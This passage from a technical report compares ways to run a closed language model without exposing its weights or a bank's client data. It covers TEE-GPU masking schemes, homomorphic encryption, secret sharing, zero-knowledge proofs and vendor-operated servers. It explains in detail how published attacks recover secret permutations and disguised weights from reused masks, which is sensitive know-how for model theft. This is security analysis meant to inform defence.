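| SLIP | The less important part of each grid | Masked | Subtracts the mask's effect and adds the secret part's result |
| Soter | All values, multiplied by a secret number | Readable | Divides by the secret number |

TransLinkGuard and Soter therefore do little to protect the customer's data. That would not matter if the bank hosted the model in its own building, but an outside host could read the activations and probably reconstruct much of the text.

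### Why designers reuse masks

In step 3, the TEE needs mW. Calculating it from scratch takes as many multiplications as calculating aW, which is the work the TEE was meant to offload. The GPU can't calculate mW either, because the host would then learn the mask.

Saini and colleagues timed the calculation of mW on a server with SGX. For the last feed-forward grid of the smaller Llama 3, it took more than 70 milliseconds per layer, or over two seconds per token across 32 layers. With a 128-token prompt, the first token of the answer appeared after 187 seconds. Their program used a single processor thread, so a whole modern server would be faster, but its processor would still have to do as much work on that grid as the GPU.

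The shortcut is to prepare K masks n₁ to n_K in advance, together with their effects n₁W to n_KW. For each new mask, the TEE draws K random multipliers α and calculates

m = α₁n₁ + … + α_Kn_K

mW = α₁(n₁W) + … + α_K(n_KW)

With K = 10, this takes 0.23 milliseconds per layer instead of 70, and the first token appears after 3.6 seconds. The stored lists use 0.7 megabytes per layer. A TEE with 128 megabytes could hold at most 56 masks per layer, and fewer in practice because it needs memory for other things.

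Soter and a similar system, TSQP, openly use stored lists of this kind to check the GPU's work. Saini and colleagues added the shortcut to their own version of TransLinkGuard, arguing that the system would otherwise be too slow to serve a large model. Their attack on that version therefore doesn't show that the original design is broken, but it leaves developers to choose between security and speed.

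### How reused masks give away the permutation

Saini and colleagues at Rutgers University assume a flawless TEE, with no side channels or physical weaknesses. The attacker controls the rest of the machine, including the operating system and the GPU, and knows the architecture and the protocol but not the masks or permutations. The attacker can also choose the activations that the TEE masks, because they come from the GPU and the host can substitute its own.

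As a toy example of the weakness, suppose a list has only four activations and the TEE stores a single mask, (1, 2, 3, 5), so K = 1. The TEE multiplies this mask by a new random number for every query. The secret permutation puts the second activation first, followed by the fourth, the first and the third.

| | Query 1 | Query 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Activations (the host knows these) | (4, 1, 0, 2) | (1, 3, 2, 0) |
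| Random multiplier (secret) | 2 | 3 |
| Masked activations (secret) | (6, 5, 6, 12) | (4, 9, 11, 15) |
| Shuffled list sent to the GPU (the host knows this) | (5, 12, 6, 6) | (9, 15, 4, 11) |

The host guesses a permutation, applies it to the known activations and subtracts the result from the list the TEE sent. For the right permutation, the residuals are (4, 10, 2, 6) and (6, 15, 3, 9). The second list is 1.5 times the first, so the two are parallel, as multiples of the same mask must be. If the host guesses that the order never changed, the residuals are (1, 11, 6, 4) and (8, 12, 2, 11), which have no common ratio. Of the 24 possible permutations, only the right one leaves parallel residuals.

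The real attack can't try every permutation, so it first learns what the masks look like. With one stored mask, every mask lies on a line. With two, every mask lies in a plane, and with K, in a K-dimensional subspace. Ten stored masks leave almost all of a 14,336-dimensional space untouched. The attack has two stages:

1. The host gives the TEE a list of zeros and gets back nothing but a shuffled mask, mρ. After K such queries, plus one or two spares, it can describe the whole subspace by a grid Q of K perpendicular directions. It then builds the filter C = I − QQᵀ, where I is the grid that leaves every list unchanged. Applying C turns any shuffled mask into zeros.

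2. The host sends a list with a 1 in the first position and zeros elsewhere. The TEE masks and shuffles it. The filter removes the mask and leaves column k of C, where k is the position to which the permutation moved the 1. The host finds k by comparing the result with the columns of C, and repeats this for every other position.

The number of queries is therefore about the length of the list plus K. Saini and colleagues timed the recovery of one layer's permutation with K = 10.

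| Model | Length of the list | Queries | Time for one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 14,336 | 14,346 | 6.2 minutes |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 21,504 | 21,514 | 14.3 minutes |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 28,672 | 28,682 | 25.4 minutes |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 53,248 | 53,258 | 100.7 minutes |

Once the host knows the permutation, it can put the grid back in order. It then uses the same procedure to find the order of the layer's output, which lets it attack the next layer. If each of the smaller Llama's 32 layers took 6.2 minutes, the whole model would take a little over three hours. The 405-billion-parameter model has 126 layers and would take about nine days, though the attack ran on a single thread and would be easy to speed up.

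The rebuilt 8-billion-parameter model got the same score as the original on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. It ran at 240 tokens a second, compared with 18 for the shielded version, so the protection made the model about 13 times slower even with the insecure shortcut. Confidential mode on a B300 GPU typically slows a model far less.

The attack fails entirely with fewer than K samples of the mask and succeeds every time with K. Keeping K secret doesn't help, because the host can collect samples until new ones stop adding new directions. Saini and colleagues also tried combining a random selection of the stored masks for each query, but the host then simply needed more samples. The attack took proportionally longer as K increased. These tests simulated the protocols, but the weakness is in the algebra and would be the same on real hardware.

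The TEE could refuse lists of zeros from the host or limit the number of queries, but Saini and colleagues did not test either defense. A filter for suspicious lists would probably delay a patient host more than stop it, because the toy case uses ordinary-looking activations.

Soter's integrity checks have the same defect. The TEE mixes test lists with known answers into the real activations to catch a GPU that returns false results, and it builds every test list from ten stored ones. An attacker who monitors two batches of traffic can find the directions common to both and use them to recognise the tests, then answer those correctly and falsify everything else. The bank would have little reason to falsify its own answers, but an intruder or an outside host might.

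### Comparing a disguised model with its public base

Earlier attacks exploited a different weakness, and they work only if the secret model descends from a public one. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so each column of weights, pictured as an arrow, points in nearly the same direction as the corresponding column in the public model. Shuffling the columns changes their order and multiplying them by secret numbers changes their lengths, but neither changes their directions. The host can therefore match each disguised column to the public one that points nearly the same way. Wang and colleagues showed in *Game of Arrows* (2025) that this attack, ArrowMatch, defeated five lightweight schemes.

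The same work proposed a repair called ArrowCloak, which turns each arrow before shuffling. It replaces a column w with

p·w + q·v

where p and q are secret numbers that differ from column to column, and v is one secret direction that all columns of the grid share. Liu and colleagues broke this in August 2026. Because every column contains some of v, it stands out as the strongest common direction in the disguised grid, and the host can calculate it and remove it. What remains of each column again resembles its public counterpart. The host then matches the columns and solves for p and q.

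The attack needs the disguised weights and the public model, but no queries to the secret model. It recovered at least 99.92% of the column matches across six tests. On three classification models, the rebuilt versions agreed with the originals on 94% to nearly 100% of inputs. ArrowCloak's designers had argued that recovering the weights was as hard as a well-known cryptographic problem. Liu and colleagues found that the designers had rewritten ArrowCloak to look like that problem but had not shown that breaking ArrowCloak would solve it.

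Using more shared directions weakens the attack. On a version of BERT, agreement with the original fell from 95.5% with 64 directions to 48% with 512, although the host still matched nearly all the columns. But BERT's lists are only 768 numbers long, so with 512 directions the TEE would do much of the multiplication it was supposed to hand over to the GPU.

In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues showed that the weight disguises of seven published schemes, including TransLinkGuard and Soter, are combinations of four operations: shuffling columns, rescaling them, altering a few scattered weights and adding a mask built from a few shared directions. Their attack, Collapse, targets the whole family by comparing several disguised versions of the same grid of weights. The host can collect a new version whenever the TEE changes its secrets. Collapse removes the mask, matches the columns with the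 public model and fine-tunes the result on less than 1% of the original training data. The researchers tested it on four models with up to 1.5 billion parameters.

| What the attacker starts from | Average accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|
| The public base model alone | 62.5% |
| Weights disguised by one of the five published schemes tested | 90.3–90.6% |
| Undisguised weights | 91.1% |

These attacks apply directly to a company that has fine-tuned an open model. They apply less well to the bank's provider, which trained its model from scratch and never published a base model. Without a published base, the host has nothing to match the columns against, so the last stage of both attacks, as described, fails.

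This gives the provider only limited reassurance. A host needs only the disguised weights to remove ArrowCloak's shared direction or run the first two stages of Collapse, so it could strip off part of the disguise and look for another way to find the order of the columns. An older version of the model might also leak, as Mistral's did, and serve as the base for attacking newer versions trained from it. The Rutgers attack doesn't need a base model.

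### Repairs proposed in 2026

Zhou and colleagues propose mixing columns with columns and rows with rows, so that no disguised column corresponds to a single original one. The copies made by Collapse averaged 62.2% against this scheme, about what an attacker gets from the public model alone. The scheme took about as long to run as ArrowCloak. But Zhou and colleagues tested it only against the unmodified attack and say they do not claim universal security. ArrowCloak also withstood the attack it was designed to stop, but a new attack broke it about a year later.

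*SpliTEE* (2026) avoids reusing masks by preparing a large store of masks with their effects and using each pair once. This removes the fixed subspace on which the Rutgers attack depends, but it requires a lot of storage. In the smaller Llama 3, a mask and its effect for each layer's last feed-forward grid contain 18,432 numbers, or about 74 kilobytes. Across 32 layers that is 2.4 megabytes per token, so a 500-token answer would use up 1.2 gigabytes.

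Trusted hardware also has to calculate the effects. The TEE could do this overnight, but at the speed Saini and colleagues measured, eight hours of work would cover fewer than 30 such answers. Saini and colleagues suggest that a trusted server could send the device batches of single-use masks. The provider's GPUs could produce the masks quickly, but they would perform as many multiplications on the masked grids as the bank's GPUs do. The bank would also need a fast connection to the provider or, if its network is isolated, regular deliveries of disks.

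SLIP also subtracts the masks' precomputed effects, so it involves the same choice between generating fresh masks and reusing old ones. Its formal guarantee would be of little use in a product that reused masks to save time.

### Talaria: the weights stay with the provider

The systems above give the host a disguised model. Talaria, which researchers at Peking University and Tencent describe in *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box*, instead leaves the weights on the provider's ordinary cloud GPUs and hides the customer's data from them. The customer controls a confidential virtual machine in the same cloud. This machine holds the KV cache and runs every operation that needs no weights: normalising the activations, comparing tokens within attention, and picking the next token. For each multiplication by weights, it sends masked activations to the GPU.

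Here the virtual machine on the customer's side has to remove mW without knowing W. At the start, it creates K base masks, which form a matrix B, and sends them to the GPU, which returns BW. For each token, the virtual machine draws fresh secret multipliers s and uses the mask m = sB. It can then calculate mW as s(BW).

The researchers tested Talaria with three attacks that reconstruct text from activations. Without protection, the strongest attack recovered about 97.5% of the tokens in prompts and answers. With Talaria, it recovered 1.34% of prompt tokens and 1.25% of answer tokens. The protected model's answers were identical to those of the unprotected model.

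These results are less reassuring than they look, because the mask formula has the weakness that the Rutgers attack exploits. K is smaller than the number of activations in a list, so all masks lie in a K-dimensional subspace. The virtual machine sends the base masks to the provider, so the provider doesn't even have to discover this subspace. Suppose a list has the two activations (4, 1), the only base mask is (1, 2), and the multiplier is 5. The GPU receives (4, 1) + 5 × (1, 2) = (9, 11). Twice the first number minus the second is 18 − 11 = 7, and for the original activations it is also 8 − 1 = 7. The mask has no effect on this combination, so the provider learns its exact value.

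The paper's appendix states that masks must not lie in a publicly known subspace, because an observer could then recover information about the activations exactly. The masks from the paper's formula do lie in such a subspace, and the paper describes no test in which the attacker first filtered out the known directions. How much text such an attacker could recover is therefore unknown.

At least in this version of the design, raising K would hide more of the prompt but reveal more about the weights. BW gives the customer's side K equations for every column of W. If K equalled the number of weights in a column, the customer could solve for all of them.

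Protecting the weights also depends on the customer being unable to look inside their own virtual machine, which holds both the activations a and the results aW. For a grid with 8,000 inputs, about 8,000 independent pairs of a and aW are enough to solve for every weight, and 16 answers of 500 tokens would supply that many. Talaria acknowledges this risk and relies on attestation and approved software to keep the customer out. Its threat model excludes side channels and physical attacks, such as cloud staff attaching a memory probe.

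The researchers also acknowledge that Talaria reveals the weight-free operations to the customer. They argue that these are largely standard and often public, though a new kind of attention would be an exception. They assume that the provider follows the protocol and doesn't return false results. The provider still learns how many tokens each request contains, because the GPU processes a separate list for each request.

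The researchers compared Talaria's speed with that of other protected methods on a server with eight NVIDIA H800 GPUs and up to 32 customers. Talaria was faster than giving each customer a separate copy of the model in a confidential virtual machine, and the gap grew with the number of customers and the size of the model. It also produced the first token sooner than the other protected methods, though unprotected inference was faster still on this measure because it can process several customers' prompts together. The comparison leaves out the most relevant competitor, a single attested copy of the model on confidential GPUs that serves all customers.

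Talaria does not satisfy the bank's rule, because client files would enter a virtual machine in the cloud. The bank could try running the virtual machine in its own building and sending out only masked activations. But a typical layer needs about four exchanges with the GPU, so a 60-layer model needs about 240 per token. If each exchange took 10 milliseconds over the network, the bank would wait about 2.4 seconds for every token.

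Yu and colleagues avoid most of these exchanges by changing the text. Their system keeps only the embedding table, about 2% of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, in a TEE on the customer's machine. Before sending activations to the provider's GPUs, it replaces rare words, and some common ones, with words of similar meaning. This made inference 29% to 38% slower than the same split without protection. But a BERT model's accuracy at judging the sentiment of film reviews fell from 90.5% to between 82.7% and 84.5%. For the bank, a rare word may well be a client's name, and replacing it could produce an answer about the wrong client, which would be worse than no answer.

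## Computing on encrypted data without trusted hardware

Every split design needs a trusted processor to add and remove the disguise. Homomorphic encryption and secure multi-party computation don't need one, so neither the provider nor the bank has to trust a chip maker. But they are thousands of times slower than ordinary inference.

### Homomorphic encryption

Suppose the bank chooses the secret key 1,001 and encrypts a number by adding a random multiple of the key. It encrypts 4 as 4 + 37 × 1,001 = 37,041, and 1 as 1 + 15 × 1,001 = 15,016. The bank sends both results to the provider, whose first neuron in the toy layer has weights 2 and −1 and bias 1. The provider calculates

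2 × 37,041 − 15,016 + 1 = 59,067

The bank divides this by 1,001 and keeps the remainder, 8, which is the neuron's correct output. The provider has not seen the inputs or the output.

This toy scheme is insecure, because anyone with a few encryptions of zero could find the key by computing their common divisor. Real schemes also add a little random noise. The noise grows with each operation, so after a limited number of multiplications in a row the server has to refresh the encrypted numbers without decrypting them, a slow procedure called bootstrapping. CKKS, the usual scheme for language models, saves time by packing tens of thousands of numbers into one encrypted block.

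The customer holds the key in this arrangement, and the server works with unencrypted weights. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the server belongs to the model's owner. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) states that it doesn't protect the weights. If the bank or a cloud company ran the server, it could copy the model as easily as from an ordinary installation. The provider could encrypt the weights under its own key instead, but the bank would then need the provider's help to decrypt every token.

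Homomorphic encryption therefore suits a bank that is allowed to send encrypted client files to the provider. Whether the bank's rule allows this is a legal question.

### What a transformer requires

Multiplying by a grid of weights takes only additions and multiplications, which CKKS supports. Attention takes more computation because it multiplies encrypted numbers by each other. The hard steps are softmax (which turns attention scores into proportions), normalisation (which rescales each list of activations) and the activation functions in the feed-forward part. They involve exponentials, divisions and square roots, which CKKS lacks.

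Programmers replace these functions with polynomials. For example, 1 + x + x²/2 approximates the exponential function. At x = 0.1 it gives 1.105, which is correct to three decimals, but at x = 5 it gives 18.5 instead of 148. Covering a wider range of inputs requires a polynomial with more terms, which means more multiplications and more bootstrapping.

This problem is worse in language models because a few activations are far larger than the rest. Fan and colleagues use two remedies from earlier work. They put fixed tokens before the prompt to stabilize the activations that follow, and they transform the weights to spread large values over many positions. They choose the ranges from sample texts and add a safety margin because an unusual prompt could produce values outside them.

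Yu, Ding and colleagues (2026) found in *ROSETTA* that the non-linear steps took more than 70% of the time per token in Cachemir. Their own system keeps the exponentials in CKKS, which handles many numbers at once, and moves division to a second scheme that looks up results in a table. This cut the time for one softmax over 1,024 numbers from 44 to 22 seconds on an ordinary processor. The approximations raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by an average of only 1.6% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

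### Secret sharing

*Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) defines secure multi-party computation as a way for several parties to calculate a joint result while learning nothing about each other's inputs beyond what the result reveals. The parties usually do this by splitting every number into random shares.

Suppose two servers keep only the last two digits of every number. The provider splits the weight 2 into 37 for server A and 65 for server B, which add up to 102 and so leave 02. The bank likewise splits the input 4 into 81 and 23. Either share alone could be any number from 0 to 99, whatever the secret is.

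The servers can add without communicating. Server A adds its shares and gets 18, server B gets 88, and 18 + 88 ends in 06, the sum of 2 and 4. Multiplication is harder because (37 + 65) × (81 + 23) includes 37 × 23 and 65 × 81, which each combine a number from server A with one from server B. A standard solution uses two random numbers, a and b, and their product c. A dealer prepares all three in advance and gives each server a share of every number.

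| | Value | Server A | Server B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight w | 2 | 37 | 65 |
| Input x | 4 | 81 | 23 |
| Random number a | 9 | 50 | 59 |
| Random number b | 5 | 71 | 34 |
| Product c = ab | 45 | 12 | 33 |

The servers exchange their shares of w − a and x − b, and both learn that these differences are −7 and −1. The differences disclose nothing about w or x, because neither server knows a or b. The product is then

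wx = c + (w − a)b + (x − b)a + (w − a)(x − b) = 45 − 35 − 9 + 7 = 8

Each server computes its part from its own shares. Server A also adds the last term and gets 72, while server B gets 36. Their sum is 108, which ends in 08.

The servers can compute a whole matrix product with one exchange, but the non-linear steps need comparisons, which take many exchanges. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) avoids many of these by having the dealer prepare keys for each non-linear step. The servers reveal a masked number to each other, and each uses its key to calculate a share of the result. The keys take up a lot of space, and the servers can use them only once, because a reused mask would reveal the difference between two activations.

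The bank could run server A and the provider server B. The bank would then hold only random shares of the weights, and the provider would receive only random shares of the client files. An intruder who broke into both servers could combine the shares. The dealer also has to be independent, because a provider that dealt the random numbers would know b and could add it to x − b to recover x, the bank's input.

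### Public architecture and visible answers

Most of these protocols hide the weights but not the architecture. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 62 systems, 49 of which protect both the input and the model. "Model" here means the weights, since the architecture, grid sizes and prompt length usually remain visible. With secret sharing, it is hard to avoid revealing the architecture because the bank's server has to perform the same steps as the provider's. A homomorphic service could presumably hide more, since the provider does nearly all the computation, but ROSETTA also assumes a public architecture.

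*SecMoE* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that in a mixture-of-experts model, a server that sees which expert runs can learn something about the customer's tokens. Its protocol selects the expert's weights without revealing the choice to the server.

The customer still sees the answers, and may see more than an API would show. In Fan and colleagues' system, the customer converts the tokens into lists of numbers before encrypting them, so it needs a copy of the embedding table, which is part of the model. If the customer's software also decrypts the scores and picks each token, the customer can see the score of every possible token.

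Das and colleagues count 55 systems that assume both sides follow the protocol and only four that are designed to handle a participant who cheats. A provider worried about a dishonest bank would want the second kind, which is slower.

### What a 500-token answer would take

The largest dense model (one without experts) that researchers have run on encrypted data grew from 0.34 billion parameters in 2022 to 7 billion in 2023 and 13 billion in 2024. According to Das and colleagues, no larger dense model has followed. A system called FLUTE reached 70 billion, but it encrypted only part of the computation.

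The table gives the best recent speeds and two older results that Das and colleagues collected: PUMA, which uses three servers, and BumbleBee, which combines homomorphic encryption with secret sharing. The last column shows the time and data for one token multiplied by 500, excluding the time to read the prompt.

| System | Hardware | Parameters | Time per token | Data per token | 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
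| Cachemir, homomorphic | GPU | 8 billion | Under 100 seconds | Encrypted input and output | Under 14 hours |
| ROSETTA, homomorphic | One A100 | 8 billion | 5.2 minutes | Encrypted input and output | 43 hours |
| FuseFSS, two servers and a dealer | One RTX PRO 6000 per server | 8 billion | 10.6 seconds | 160 gigabytes of keys, plus messages | 1.5 hours, 80 terabytes of keys |
| PUMA, three servers | Fast local network | 7 billion | 164 seconds | 2.1 gigabytes | 23 hours, 1 terabyte |
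| BumbleBee, two parties | Ordinary processors | 7–13 billion | 14 minutes | 5.6 gigabytes | Nearly 5 days, 2.8 terabytes |

The two homomorphic encryption results conflict. ROSETTA reimplemented Cachemir in its own software and measured 8.2 minutes per token, about five times the figure in the Cachemir paper, although the two papers share three authors. ROSETTA's own figure adds up separately timed parts and does not come from one complete run. Without an explanation for the gap, a fair summary is between one and a half and five minutes per token.

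The FuseFSS figure is for one pass over 64 tokens. The time grew linearly across passes over 16, 32 and 64 tokens, and extrapolating to a single token gives about 4.8 seconds and 59 gigabytes of keys. If the servers cached earlier results, 500 tokens might take 40 minutes and 30 terabytes of keys. That excludes the time to deliver the keys, about 47 seconds per token over a 10-gigabit-per-second link. Ma and colleagues treat the weights as public unless they state otherwise, so hiding them could increase these figures.

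Distance between the servers adds delay. For BERT-base, a model with 110 million parameters, Ma and colleagues measured 1.15 seconds and projected 3.4 seconds over a local network and 9.9 seconds over a slower long-distance one.

Processing the prompt also takes time. Fan and colleagues needed 366 seconds for a 128-token prompt with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on one H100. Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. A loan file could easily be 50 times as long as that prompt. Memory is another constraint. *Cerium* (2025) describes encrypted inference with this model as a terabyte-scale workload. The unencrypted weights occupy only 16 gigabytes at two bytes each.

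In Saini and colleagues' test, the same Llama model generated 240 tokens a second without protection, so 500 tokens would take about two seconds. ROSETTA would take roughly 75,000 times as long, and FuseFSS about 2,500 times as long. The tests used different hardware, but Das and colleagues also put the slowdown at 1,000 to 100,000 times.

They also project the older systems to a model with 405 billion parameters. One token would take from 6.4 minutes to 23 hours, depending on the method, so a 500-token answer would take from about two days to more than a year. The fastest method would use up about 2.5 petabytes of keys for that answer. The bank's model is larger, though it would run only some of its experts for each token.

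### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that a statement is true without learning the secret behind it. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) describes the usual arrangement for a language model. The provider publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without disclosing them, and returns a proof with each answer. The customer can use the proof to check that the committed weights and a public architecture produced that answer from the prompt.

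Such a proof would stop a provider from charging for its best model while running a cheaper one. It does not hide the prompt, because whoever makes the proof has to run the model on readable text. *NanoZK* (2026) states this limit and leaves hiding prompts to the other two methods. The proof also does not show that the committed weights belong to a good model.

Checking a proof is much faster than making one. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that the zkLLM system took 388 seconds to prove a run of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 2.4 seconds to check the 183-kilobyte proof. The paper's own method produces proofs in milliseconds, but each proof includes some of the model's weights, which rules the method out for a closed model. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) reduces the work for mixture-of-experts models by never reading the experts that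 did not run.

### Is trusted hardware the only practical option?

Chrapek and colleagues wrote in 2025 that trusted execution environments were the only viable way to protect language-model inference. They put the overhead of homomorphic encryption at up to 10,000 times, noted that even simple image recognition took minutes, and doubted that it could handle language models at all. That doubt is out of date, because researchers have since run an 8-billion-parameter model on encrypted data, but the judgement about speed still holds. In Chrapek and colleagues' tests, processors with a trusted execution environment produced each token of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 in under 200 milliseconds, without a GPU.

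A method's viability depends on its security as well as its speed. A memory probe can defeat trusted hardware but not secret sharing, which never puts the complete weights on the bank's server. Chrapek and colleagues acknowledge that trusted hardware lacks the formal guarantees of cryptography.

Researchers who build cryptographic systems are more hopeful. Ma and colleagues say earlier work shows that secure transformer inference "can be practical", and ROSETTA describes its results as showing potential for deployment. Progress has been fast for small models. A system by You and colleagues ran BERT-base in 24.6 seconds on one A100, about 24 times faster than the 602 seconds reported for an earlier system. Das and colleagues warn against reading such figures as purely advances in cryptography. They found that none of the 62 systems they examined owed its headline gain to a better protocol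 alone, and that only one of the 1,891 possible pairs of systems was directly comparable.

A provider could also encrypt less by using one of the recent homomorphic systems that leave public parts of the prompt readable. The bank could then send its standard instructions unencrypted and encrypt only the client's text. *NanoZK* suggests reserving proofs for medical or legal decisions, where waiting some minutes is acceptable.

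Today, the bank could most plausibly use a small model to sort short documents overnight. The system from You et al. runs BERT-base in 15 seconds on one H100, so it could classify 1,000 short documents in about four hours. The provider would keep the weights on its own server and the bank would keep the key, but the model would only label documents, not answer questions about a loan.

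## Vendor-operated servers in clouds and customer buildings

Cryptography is too slow for the bank's model, and current trusted hardware can't protect against an owner with a memory probe. Companies that sell the largest closed models mostly rely on a trusted operator instead, usually a cloud company. The operator holds the weights and runs the model, while the customer gets an API and no administrative access to the machines. The machines are usually in the operator's data centre but can be in the customer's.

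### Closed models in a cloud company's data centre

Customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS) can use models from Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies through Amazon Bedrock. According to OpenAI (2026), by December 2026 its models had been on Bedrock for less than six months and had grown faster than any other provider's. AWS's documentation on data protection in Bedrock says that the provider delivers its model to AWS, which copies it into accounts that belong to the Bedrock team. Neither the provider nor customers can enter those accounts, so the provider can't see prompts or answers and customers can't look for the weights. Both depend on AWS, whose machines hold the weights and the customers' files in readable form during inference.

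AWS also sells Claude through Claude Platform on AWS, which gives customers less privacy from Anthropic than Bedrock does. AWS says that it runs the inference software in Bedrock, while Anthropic operates Claude Platform on AWS and leaves only login, access control and billing to AWS. Anthropic lists itself as the processor of inference data for Claude Platform and AWS as the processor for Bedrock. Of the two, a bank that wanted to hide its client files from Anthropic would have to choose Bedrock.

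Google's equivalent of Bedrock, long known as Vertex AI, offers both Claude and Google's own Gemini models. Google has the same role as AWS when it hosts Claude. It is both provider and operator for Gemini, so no other company has to hold the weights, but the bank's prompts go to the model's owner.

In both clouds a contract limits what the operator may do. AWS adds a technical barrier, the Nitro System. On an ordinary server an administrator can log in to the hypervisor and read the virtual machines' memory. In Nitro servers, AWS moved networking, storage and management to separate cards, kept only a small hypervisor on the main processor and left out any way to log in. AWS says neither its staff nor its systems can log in to these servers or read virtual machines' memory or customer data on encrypted disks.

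A confidential virtual machine encrypts memory because it treats the hypervisor as hostile, whereas a Nitro customer trusts the hypervisor and AWS, which wrote it. AWS also writes the firmware and updates it while the machines are running. A curious engineer would find no way in, but AWS itself could presumably build one if it decided to or if a government forced it to. AWS says its service terms include its technical protections, so building a way in could breach the contract. It also says that the security firm NCC Group has validated Nitro's design.

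### Insiders at the computing suppliers

A cloud company's employees are insiders whom the AI provider did not hire and can't supervise. In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there that Anthropic was probably breaking its own security commitments for this reason. Anthropic had promised to protect the weights of its strongest models against most attackers, including corporate espionage teams, though not against the most sophisticated insiders. Habryka reasoned that weights can't be safer than the companies that host them, and that Anthropic would be unlikely to stop a team inside one of those companies from using its access to the machines to steal the model.

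Jason Clinton, a senior security officer at Anthropic, replied that the company applied the same protections everywhere it deployed its models, including in clouds, and had made no exceptions. He added that he could not discuss particular partnerships.

Anthropic promised to resist corporate espionage teams but not sophisticated insiders, and the disagreement is partly about which of these a thief at Amazon would be. A group of employees acting on an executive's orders looks like a corporate espionage team, while an engineer who maintains the Bedrock accounts looks more like a sophisticated insider. Clinton's reply makes clear whether Anthropic thinks its policy applies to clouds, but it doesn't give outsiders a way to check whether the protections would work, and a company that keeps its security arrangements confidential can't easily provide one.

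Nitro helps with part of this problem, because AWS staff can't copy the weights from a server's memory if they can't read it. But the Bedrock team also installs the program that decrypts and loads the model, and someone who could alter that program unnoticed could copy the weights without reading the memory from outside.

The suppliers have mixed motives. Amazon and Google have each invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, so a theft would reduce the value of their holdings. But they also compete with Anthropic. Amazon released its own open model, Ergo, the same week it announced Claude for customers' buildings.

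### AWS AI Factories

Amazon introduced AI Factories in December 2025 and compared them to a private AWS Region. A Region is a group of AWS data centres that serves one area. An AI Factory is a smaller installation of the same equipment in a building that the customer owns or leases. It serves that customer or a group the customer chooses, such as several government agencies. The first version included Bedrock. AWS added Claude on 2 December 2026 and now also lists OpenAI's models, with inference "running entirely within your own data center".

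| Party | What it supplies | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Space, electricity and cooling | Who may use the service and which data go in |
| AWS | Chips, networking, storage, software and staff | How the machines run and who maintains them |
| Anthropic or OpenAI | The model | With AWS, which models each country gets |

Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026) says customers need to provide only space and power, whereas Wheatley writes that they supply the data-centre hardware. The chips are Amazon's Trainium accelerators or NVIDIA GPUs. AWS estimates that installation takes three to six months once the site is ready.

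The bank's staff can't administer the equipment, because AWS allows only its own personnel to operate it. The bank can negotiate requirements for those people, such as a certain nationality or security clearance, but it must let them in. KBY Technologies' *Claude On Premises* (2026) advises customers to adapt their rules on access, escorts and out-of-hours work, since two companies' employees will share the room.

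### What "zero operator access" covers

The servers in an AI Factory rely on Nitro v7, the newest version of AWS's cards. Hardwareluxx's *Trainium3SR und Trainium4* (2026) describes it as a network card that takes work off the main processor and carries up to 1.6 terabits a second, four times its predecessor's rate. Amazon says that Nitro v7 provides "Zero Operator Access" for both Trainium and NVIDIA chips, and that Bedrock also supports this during inference. Earlier versions already kept staff out of the virtual machine's memory, but Amazon's new claim explicitly covers the accelerators, which hold the weights and prompts most of the time.

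The operator in this phrase is AWS. Amazon promises that AWS employees can't read what the bank's staff type, Claude's answers or the files the staff upload. It also promises that model providers have no access to these data and that neither AWS nor the providers train on them.

A buyer should ask whether anyone outside AWS has tested this barrier, and which machines have it. NCC Group published its review of Nitro in 2023, before this version existed, and *Claude on-premises* (Cornelißen, 2026) found no independent test of the new claim. Hardwareluxx reports that the first type of AWS server with Nitro v7 cards is network-optimised, has no AI accelerators and is still in preview. AI Factories may be getting the cards before AWS's ordinary cloud does, but a customer should have the contract specify them.

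Even so, the barrier is stronger than a promise to delete logs, which is what Palantir wanted from Anthropic. Cornelißen cites The Register, which called a no-retention commitment "a promise rather than a technical barrier".

### What still passes through an outside Region

Suppose a loan officer at the bank asks Claude about a client's file. AWS installs a private connection point at the site, so the question travels from the bank's network to the AI Factory without crossing the public internet. HeadTopics' *AWSがAnthropicやOpenAIのAIモデルをオンプレミスで提供開始* (2026) describes an Anthropic system diagram in which Claude's processing of the question, the automated safety checks and any data the system retains are all in the customer's data centre.

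The same diagram shows management and software updates passing through an outside AWS Region. Cloud engineers distinguish the data plane, which does the customer's work, from the control plane, which creates machines, sets permissions and adds capacity. In an AI Factory, the data plane is on site, but the bank's administrators reach the control plane through the console and API addresses of a "parent" Region, so an instruction to give a new employee access leaves the building.

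Client files can also leave if the bank connects the AI Factory to a service in the parent Region. Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) notes that the data plane stays local unless the customer chooses to make such a connection. A programmer could do this by saving Claude's answers to ordinary AWS storage, perhaps without realising that it broke the bank's rule. The bank should block these services by default.

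Metadata are harder to assess. AWS must know whether its machines work and probably how heavily the bank uses them, at least for billing. KBY Technologies recommends asking which logs, measurements and maintenance data leave the premises and where they go. If the parent Region is abroad, the answer may matter to a bank whose regulator, like Turkey's, wants both systems and data kept in the country.

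Keeping the data on site also leaves a legal problem. AWS and Anthropic are American companies, and the US CLOUD Act can oblige such companies to hand over data they control, even data stored in another country. Cornelißen points out that the two companies have not said in their announcements how far the law reaches if, as AWS says, it has no technical access to the machine. AWS could truthfully tell a court that it has no access, but it is unclear whether the court could then order it to change the firmware.

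### What the companies say about the weights

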